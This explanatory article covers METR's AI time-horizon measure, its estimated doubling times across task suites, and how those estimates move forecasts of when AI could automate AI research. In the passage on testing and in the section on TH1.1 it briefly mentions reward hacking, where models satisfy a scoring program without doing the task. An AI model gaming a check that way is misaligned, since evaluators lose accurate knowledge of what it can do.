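# How the Estimated Doubling Time of AI Time Horizons Changes Forecasts of Automated AI Research

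## What is an AI time horizon, and what does its doubling time measure?

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a time horizon of two hours should succeed on roughly half of its attempts at tasks that take a competent professional two hours. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's fits to models from 2023 or 2024 onward give a shorter doubling time of roughly three to four and a half months. Forecasters use the doubling time to estimate when AI could automate AI research, and the dates they forecast depend heavily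 on which figure they use.

### Timing people, then testing models

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. One of the shortest is picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors, takes eight hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version TH1.1.

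Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed. Most are contractors with about five years of relevant experience. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones as the task's human time. It uses this average because completion times are skewed by a few very slow successes, and because this average predicts AI performance better than the ordinary one. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For tasks without a usable time, METR uses expert estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 lack a usable time, and that tasks usually have about four human attempts.

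The AI model attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements, each model gets six independent runs at each task, with limits on time and on how much text it may produce. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff also look for reward hacking, where the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore those runs.

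### From success rates to a single duration

Models nearly always succeed at tasks that are short for people and mostly fail at long ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a plain-language account of the 2025 study, the best models of the day succeeded almost every time at tasks under four minutes and less than a tenth of the time at tasks over about four hours. To find where a given model crosses from one to the other, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes:

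log( p / (1 − p) ) = β × (log h − log t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, and *t* is the time the task takes a human. *h* and *β* are the values that best fit the model's record. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and *p* is 50%, which makes *h* the time horizon. *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

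When *β* = 1, the odds of success are *h* divided by *t*. A model with a two-hour horizon then has odds of two to one on one-hour tasks (67%), four to one on half-hour tasks (80%), and one to two on four-hour tasks (33%). Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is therefore half an hour. For other values of *β*, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of one or a little less.

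METR would also like to report the horizon at 99% reliability, which many uses of AI need. But that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would be enough to make the estimate wrong.

The method comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests. Testers normally estimate a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly, which gives a scale with no natural unit. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance from the time it takes humans, so it can express a model's ability in minutes and hours. This makes the result easy to understand, but it assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

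Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by estimating the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range take people very different amounts of time but are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the doublings soon after it probably represent less progress than later ones.

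### What the number does not mean

The hours in an AI's time horizon measure how long people take to do a task, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. In a 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the 2025 study, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous fixes.

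A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

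The human times used to measure a horizon also come from people who are skilled but new to the project. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real repairs to METR's code and compared the people who maintained that code with outside contractors. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors needed roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and the AI models' success rates matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can do about what a capable freelancer does on the first day, which is much less than an experienced employee does in eight hours.

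The largest gap is between METR's tasks and the rest of human work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, though it found similar exponential growth in the other domains it has examined. Its tasks are also unusually clean, with clear instructions, one agent working alone, and answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a resource that runs out, and found that the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point at a given task length. Success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. However, none of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

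METR has since tried to extend its measurements further in that direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models remained weaker where the work calls for judgment. Asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this is a weakness in the work whose automation forecasters want to date.

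### The trend line and its slope

A time horizon describes one model, so to measure the rate of progress, METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates. A frontier model is one whose time horizon was the highest measured when it was released. METR leaves weaker models out of the fit because it is meant to measure how fast the best models are improving. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. If the horizon grows by a constant factor each year, the points fall on a straight line.

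METR fits that line by ordinary least squares, the standard method of minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. The slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is one divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues got a slope of about 0.147 doublings a month, or one doubling every 6.8 months (207 days), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. That is a factor of about 3,300, or between 11 and 12 doublings in a little over six years. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate changes the line's height but barely changes its slope.

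As far as anyone can tell, very little of this straightness comes from the method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, which they do not dispute. Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting a straight line to the raw horizons instead of their logarithms, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Both fitted poorly compared with the exponential.

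The slope of the trend is also more robust than the individual horizon estimates. If METR's tasks are, say, twice as easy for AI as their human times suggest, every horizon estimate is too high by a similar factor, which shifts the line up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

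Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon multiplies by 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 times | 256 times |

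A difference of a few months in doubling time compounds into a large difference in annual growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 revision, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The faster growth coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning might explain the faster growth since 2024, but they could not tell whether it was a one-time boost.

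### Why forecasters use it

Most AI benchmarks are of little use for long-range forecasting because models go from failing almost everything to passing almost everything within a few years, and a score of 90% doesn't indicate what comes next. The time horizon put GPT-2 and o3 on one scale, which has no ceiling in principle, though any actual set of tasks does. METR's tasks also involve software and machine learning engineering, which make up much of the daily work of an AI company, so progress on them bears more directly on automating AI research than progress on exam questions would. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, on recent trends, AI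 agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that some economic models predict many years of progress would then happen within months.

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings from a starting horizon to a target horizon and multiplies that number by the doubling time. The target is the time horizon the forecaster assumes is needed for a given degree of automation.

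METR publishes the starting horizon for a forecast, but its estimates for the newest models are imprecise. The starting horizon can also rise quickly, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, took the roughly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, applied a little under two doublings a year, and got somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace was the right one to use. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1.

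Forecasters choose the target horizon by judgment. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to one month, or 167 working hours. They relied on researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month per task would exceed humans at writing large software applications and making scientific discoveries. They also noted that new employees begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context of a job the way a person does. Yet in the same paper they expected substantial automation of AI research to begin once horizons reached tens of hours. A 20-hour target is about three doublings below a 167-hour one.

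## How far does a forecast date move when the doubling time changes?

The calculation behind a forecast date has four inputs: a starting date, a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. Written out, it is

date = *T*₀ + *d* × log₂( *H* / *h*₀ )

Here *T*₀ is the release date of the model the forecast starts from, *h*₀ is that model's time horizon, *H* is the target horizon, and *d* is the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings from *h*₀ to *H*. For example, going from 5 hours to 40 hours is a factor of eight, or three doublings.

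The formula assumes that *d* stays constant until the target and each doubling is as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that the second assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, but forecasts now start well above that range.

### One forecast in full

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes on the TH1.1 task suite. Suppose the target is a month of full-time work, which is 167 hours or 10,020 minutes. That is 31.3 times the starting horizon, or about five doublings (log₂ 31.3 ≈ 4.97).

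METR's TH1.1 release gave three doubling times: 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. At 196.5 days, the roughly five doublings take 976 days, which puts the work-month horizon in late July 2028. At 130.8 days they take 650 days, which moves the date to early September 2027, and at 88.6 days they take 440 days, which moves it to early February 2027. The starting model and the target are the same in all three cases, so the gap of nearly 18 months between the earliest and latest dates comes entirely from the choice of fitting window.

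The table repeats the calculation for a 20-hour target and for a work-year of 2,000 hours. It also gives the dates calculated from a newer starting model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Start | Target | Doublings needed | At 196.5 days | At 130.8 days | At 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) | 20 hours | 1.9 | December 2026 | July 2026 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 167 hours | 5.0 | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
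| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,000 hours | 8.6 | July 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | 20 hours | 0.7 | June 2026 | May 2026 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 167 hours | 3.8 | February 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,000 hours | 7.4 | January 2030 | September 2028 | November 2027 |

The doubling time hardly matters for the 20-hour target. All six dates fall in 2026, and the three that start from Opus 4.6 are less than three months apart. The choice of window therefore matters little if automation of AI research will start at time horizons of tens of hours, but it matters a great deal if automation needs a horizon of a work-year.

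### Errors in the doubling time and errors in the horizon

The formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left, so an error in the doubling time moves the forecast date more when the target is further away. If *d* is 10 days too long, the forecast date is 50 days late for a target five doublings away and 86 days late for one 8.6 doublings away.

An error in the measured or target horizon shifts the forecast date by the same amount however far away the target is. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was half of what METR measured, the date is off by one doubling time, about six and a half months at the slow rate and three at the fast one. A target that is wrong by a factor of two has the same effect. In general, an error by a factor *k* moves the date by *d* × log₂ *k*, where *d* is the doubling time, so even very large errors move it only moderately. If every measured horizon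 were ten times too high, the dates would slip by 21 months with a doubling time of 196.5 days and by 10 months with one of 88.6 days.

METR's confidence intervals imply that errors in the doubling time and in the starting horizon matter about equally for forecasts of a work-month horizon. The 130.8-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Starting from Opus 4.5, that puts the work-month horizon between May 2027 and February 2028, a range of nine months. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon is 170 to 729 minutes, or 2.1 doublings, which also take nine months at 130.8 days each. For a work-year horizon, the range due to the doubling time grows to 15 months, while the range due to the starting horizon is still nine.

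ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that the horizon estimate plays a larger role, since the horizons may be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts a forecast by that much only when the target is 12 doublings away. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, 12 doublings lead to about 49,000 hours, or some 25 years of work, which is further than most forecasters need to go. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. That would make every date in the table two to four months earlier at the slow rate and one to two months earlier at the fast rate.

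That analysis kept the tasks the same, and the slope moved by more when METR changed them. On the older suite, TH1, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 and a doubling time since 2023 of 165.3 days. Extrapolating from those figures gives a horizon of one work-month in March 2028. The newer suite, TH1.1, gives September 2027 for the same model and window. Its higher horizon estimate accounts for less than one month of the six-and-a-half-month difference, and its shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

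Even so, the fitting window has a larger effect than any of these errors. Changing it shortens the doubling time by 55%, from 196.5 days to 88.6. That moves the work-month date nearly 18 months earlier and the work-year date 30 months earlier.

### Starting from a newer model

Opus 4.5 is a convenient starting point because METR published its horizon together with the three doubling times. The estimate fell slightly after METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 in its regularization, a setting that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours instead of 5.3. The difference is an eighth of a doubling, which delays the forecast dates by 24 days at the slow rate and 11 at the fast one.

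Starting from a newer model makes more difference. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours rules out Claude Mythos Preview, so the best candidate is Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra notes that Anthropic released it only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that interval, a doubling time of 196.5 days would have raised the horizon from 5.3 hours to 6.9, and one of 88.6 days would have raised it to 9.4, both below the roughly 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6.

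Starting from Opus 4.6 therefore makes every date earlier, but by unequal amounts. The work-month date comes five months earlier at the slow rate and only one month earlier at the fast rate, because most of the gain was already expected at the fast rate. The gap between the two dates shrinks from nearly 18 months to a little over 13. The gap shrinks whenever the frontier moves up, because fewer doublings remain over which the two rates can diverge.

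The horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings. With a doubling time of 196.5 days, the work-month date could fall anywhere from October 2026 to October 2028. With a doubling time of 88.6 days, the range is June 2026 to April 2027. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally. She points out that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR more often has to guess how long those take a person. In TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

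If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, then by early December the best models should have reached about 35 hours at the slow rate, 60 at the middle rate, and 128 at the fast one. These numbers are far enough apart that a good measurement could show which doubling time is right. But all three are above the 16-hour limit of TH1.1, the suite that produced the doubling times, so it cannot distinguish between them. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

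### Moving the target

A work-year is about 12 times as long as a work-month, so reaching it takes about 3.6 more doublings. Raising the target from a work-month to a work-year adds 23 months to the forecast if the doubling time is 196.5 days, 15 months if it is 130.8 days, and 10 months if it is 88.6 days. The effects of the target and the doubling time depend on each other because the wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. A forecaster who is unsure of both therefore has a much wider range of dates than one who is unsure of only one. In the table, the dates projected from Opus 4.5 for these two targets run from February 2027 to July 2030.

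A short doubling time can make up for a very demanding target. Starting from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 88.6 days puts a one-work-year time horizon in December 2027, seven months before a doubling time of 196.5 days puts a one-work-month horizon. At the faster rate, even a target of 11,000 hours, about five and a half years of work, would be reached in July 2028. Two people who give the same date may therefore disagree about both how fast AI is improving and what automating research takes. If they both adopted the same new estimate of the doubling time, their dates would differ.

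The target is uncertain partly because it depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, requiring 80% success on month-long tasks instead of 50% adds 2 to 2.6 doublings. That adds 13 to 17 months at the slow rate and about 6 to 7.5 months at the fast one.

The work-month target also depends on who does the work. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code held for larger projects, a month of an experienced employee's work would be 835 to 3,000 hours on METR's scale, and the target would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings further away. The gap is probably smaller for a month-long project, since a newcomer has time to learn the code and benefit from knowing it. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who means a month of an experienced employee's work should use a target closer to the work-year rows of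 the table.

### The original paper's extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues made their own forecast for the 167-hour horizon and tested how far noise in their data could move it. For each possible source of error in turn, they applied 10,000 random perturbations to the data and recorded the forecast date each one produced.

In three of the tests, Kwa and colleagues used bootstrapping, repeatedly resampling their tasks, runs and models to see how much the answer depended on the particular sample. In a fourth, they varied analytical choices, such as the strength of the regularization and whether to give less weight to groups of similar tasks. In a fifth, they multiplied each task's human time by a random factor drawn from the variation among their human testers.

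The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction gives the later end as mid-2031). Kwa and colleagues explain that this range is narrow for a forecast several years ahead because their data make a doubling time much longer than eight months unlikely. At the time of the paper, the best model was OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, which was 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. Over 6.5 doublings, lengthening the doubling time from 207 days to eight months delays the date by only about eight months.

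Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow interval does not allow for a change in the trend or for the possibility that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. They attribute most of their uncertainty to these two things. When they fitted the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, about half of the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in that fit because it rested on only seven frontier models. But its most likely dates are before the start of the main interval, as are the dates from the two shorter doubling times in TH1.1, which give September and February 2027 from Opus 4.5. Perturbing the data within one fitting window does not account for the error from choosing the wrong window.

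### The latest model or the fitted line?

The paper's central date, mid-2029, is about half a year later than the formula gives when it starts from o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and 6.5 doublings of 207 days lead from there to December 2028. The paper's date is probably later because it extrapolates the fitted line, and o3 was above that line. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 exceeded the long-run trend by more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.006). Half a year is a little under one doubling, so the line implies a time horizon of around an hour for the best model of April 2025.

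Frontier models are the ones that set records, and some records are partly due to lucky measurements. Starting a forecast from the trend line reduces this problem because the line averages over many models. However, the wide intervals for individual models make this benefit look larger than it is. According to Kwa and colleagues, the errors are highly correlated between models, and a shared error shifts the line too.

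The larger problem with the long-window line is that recent models are well above it. A line that reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 and doubles every 207 days is at about two hours in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 measured 5.3. It reaches 12 hours in about May 2027, some 15 months after the release of Opus 4.6. Forecasting from that line today therefore implies that the frontier will not advance for more than a year. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is about twice the line's value for February 2026.

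This leaves two more plausible ways to extrapolate. The first starts from the newest reliable model and applies the long-window doubling time, which gives February 2028 for the work-month. This treats the recent gains as real but assumes that the next ones will come at the older, slower pace. The second applies a recent-window doubling time, which gives June or January 2027. A line fitted only to recent models also passes closer to them, so it makes less difference whether the forecast starts from the line or from the latest model.

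## Where do the seven-month and four-month estimates come from?

METR has refitted the trend several times since March 2025, as companies released new models and METR changed its tasks. The long-window estimate has stayed close to 200 days. The recent-window estimate has ranged from 89 to about 165 days, depending on where the window starts and which task suite METR used.

### The 2025 paper

In March 2025 METR published the first version of its paper, covering 13 models. The oldest was GPT-2, from 2019, and the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months and added only that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024".

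METR partly tested that suspicion. The TH1 suite includes 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure models from before 2023. METR left these out and refitted the trend for models from 2023 to 2025 on the longer tasks alone. The resulting growth rate was within 11% of the rate since 2019, so the evidence for a faster trend was weak at that point.

The evidence for a recent speedup became stronger when Kwa and colleagues revised their paper to include o3. The revised paper covers 12 frontier models and estimates a long-run doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than the long-run rate, which corresponds to a doubling time of roughly 172 days. The estimate from 2024 models alone was 143 days, or 4.7 months.

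That is METR's earliest estimate close to four months, and it was based on very few models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's original remark as a doubling every three to five months, based on six data points, and calls it "pretty speculative".

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, and found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. They suspected that the true doubling time was longer. The benchmark's human times are estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code, and METR's contractors took longer than estimated on the easiest repairs. Underestimating the times for easy tasks lowers the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the trend line too steep.

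### New models on the old tasks

METR kept adding models to TH1 during 2025. In August, after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. He had thought even faster progress possible, because he had seen reasonable arguments that companies would scale up reinforcement learning quickly enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

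Greenblatt's estimate of 185 days and the 143 days in Kwa and colleagues' paper are both nominally for 2024 on the same suite. They probably differ because the calculations included different models, which can change the result when a single year has only a handful of frontier models.

By January 2026, METR had TH1 estimates for 33 models, 17 of which were frontier models when they came out. The newest was Claude Opus 4.5. The long-window estimate of the doubling time was 195.8 days, only 5% shorter than the paper's 207 days, although METR had added data from most of a year of faster growth. The estimate changed little because a fit that starts in 2019 responds slowly to new data.

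### New tasks and a steeper recent trend

METR released TH1.1 in January 2026 and compared the doubling times on the two suites. The table gives METR's figures, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR published them. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change in doubling time | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days, with TH1 estimates for the models before 2023 | +0.4% | −0.4% |
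| 2023 onward | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | −21% | +26% |
| 2024 onward | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | −19% | +23% |

The doubling time in the middle row is about 20% shorter under TH1.1 (130.8 days) than under TH1 (165.3 days), so the growth rate is about 25% faster, not 20% faster as METR described it. If the doubling time falls by a fraction *x*, the growth rate rises by *x* / (1 − *x*), which is 0.25 when *x* is 0.2. The horizon doubles 2.2 times a year at the TH1 rate and 2.8 times at the TH1.1 rate, which is 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year.

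For the 2023 window, much of the case for a faster recent trend came from the change of tasks between TH1 and TH1.1. On TH1, the interval for models since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-window estimate of 195.8, so it was reasonable to think the trend had not changed since 2019. The TH1.1 interval ends at 161 days, which makes that view much harder to defend. The 2024 window depends less on the suite, because even on TH1 its growth rate was 80% above the long-run rate, but METR published no interval for that window.

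### How the tasks changed the slope

To build TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 102 of the original 170 unchanged. The new tasks all came from HCAST, the collection that had supplied most of the longer tasks in TH1, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. The tasks METR removed or revised were generally confusing, incorrectly scored or easy to pass by reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

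METR then tested 14 models on the new suite. It published the old and new estimates for these seven:

| Model | Released | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
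| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On TH1.1, the horizon estimates for 2023 models fell and those for 2025 models rose, so the trend line became steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 21 months apart, the horizon rose 16-fold on TH1 and 59-fold on TH1.1. Nearly all the progress made during 2023 also disappears on TH1.1, where the March and November versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon. On TH1, the November version's horizon was more than 50% longer than the March version's.

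The large falls in GPT-4's estimated horizon may not mean that its performance changed much. Its horizon lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a modest change in the success rate can shift the estimated horizon a lot.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This seems to have had little effect on the estimates. METR ran the old tasks on both systems with five models. GPT-4o, o3 and Opus 4.5 had shorter horizons on Inspect, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had longer ones. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores, and both did better on Vivaria. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 when METR changed only the software, so its rise to 320 must come from the new tasks or from chance, as must o3's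 rise. Inspect cannot explain the fall in the horizon of the March version of GPT-4 either, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model became unavailable.

The 2023 fits on the two suites also use overlapping but not identical sets of models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models because companies had withdrawn some of the others, some needed a substantially different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each set a record on TH1, but METR had not yet tested them on TH1.1. The TH1 record rose only gradually over this period, from o3's 94 minutes in April 2025 to 173 minutes in mid-November, so leaving these models out probably steepened the TH1.1 line somewhat. METR's comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of the new tasks.

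METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considered TH1.1 a better suite and accepted a small change in what it was estimating. The doubling times of 165 and 131 days therefore describe progress on somewhat different mixes of tasks. The new estimate is only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but about two thirds of TH1.1's tasks came from TH1, so the two estimates should have agreed more closely than the interval suggests.

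### Why the seven-month figure did not change

The long-window estimate, which starts in 2019, was 195.8 days on TH1 and 196.5 days on TH1.1. These figures are not fully independent, because both fits use the same TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR tested only models from 2023 onward on the new suite, because the three earlier ones would have needed substantial changes to the program that lets a model use tools.

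Those three points strongly influence the slope because they are so much older than the rest. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019. Over the 2,475 days from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 13.1 times on TH1 and 13.2 times on TH1.1, or once every 189 days on the old suite and every 187 on the new one. The horizon estimates for models from 2023 fell by much more, but those models are closer to the middle of the period, and lowering points near the middle of a line moves it down without tilting it much. METR did find that the stitched series was slightly less straight than the old one.

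Dividing the period at GPT-4's release in March 2023 shows where the bend is. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled every 203 days on TH1 and every 222 days in the stitched series. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 172 days on TH1 and every 151 days on TH1.1. So the change of suite lowered GPT-4, which made the years before it look slower and the years after it look faster, and the average over the whole period barely moved. (These figures compare only the first and last models of each stretch, so they differ a little from METR's fits.)

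The stitching may not have distorted the results much. HCAST tasks take people at least about a minute, so adding more of them would probably not have changed the estimate for a model with a two-second time horizon. Still, the two long-window figures agree largely because of the stitching. Their agreement shows that the new data are compatible with a seven-month average since 2019, but it is not an independent measurement of that average.

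### The TH1.1 estimate after January

METR added more models to its measurements page in early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In March it corrected the regularization mistake, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. According to Metavert, METR's fit as of October put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The January figure was 130.8 days, so neither the correction nor the new models changed the estimate much.

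This estimate, 4.2 to 4.3 months, is the best-supported version of the four-month figure because it has an uncertainty interval and comes from the better of the two suites. But its data end in the spring of 2026. METR last added a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, and in August its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon.

### The November 2026 update

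Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, with a new set of tasks, TH2, alongside those of TH1.1. The resulting doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news outlet The Information.

TH2's longer tasks let METR measure models that were too capable for TH1.1. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the new task of designing evaluations, which no program can score, and that a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". There are too few judgment tasks like this one to say how fast models are improving on them, so the 3.6-month doubling time is best understood as applying to work that a program can check.

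Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, estimates that were too low for easy tasks made the trend too steep, and so the doubling time too short. Estimates that are too high for the longest tasks in TH2 would have the same effect, because the newest models' horizons depend on them.

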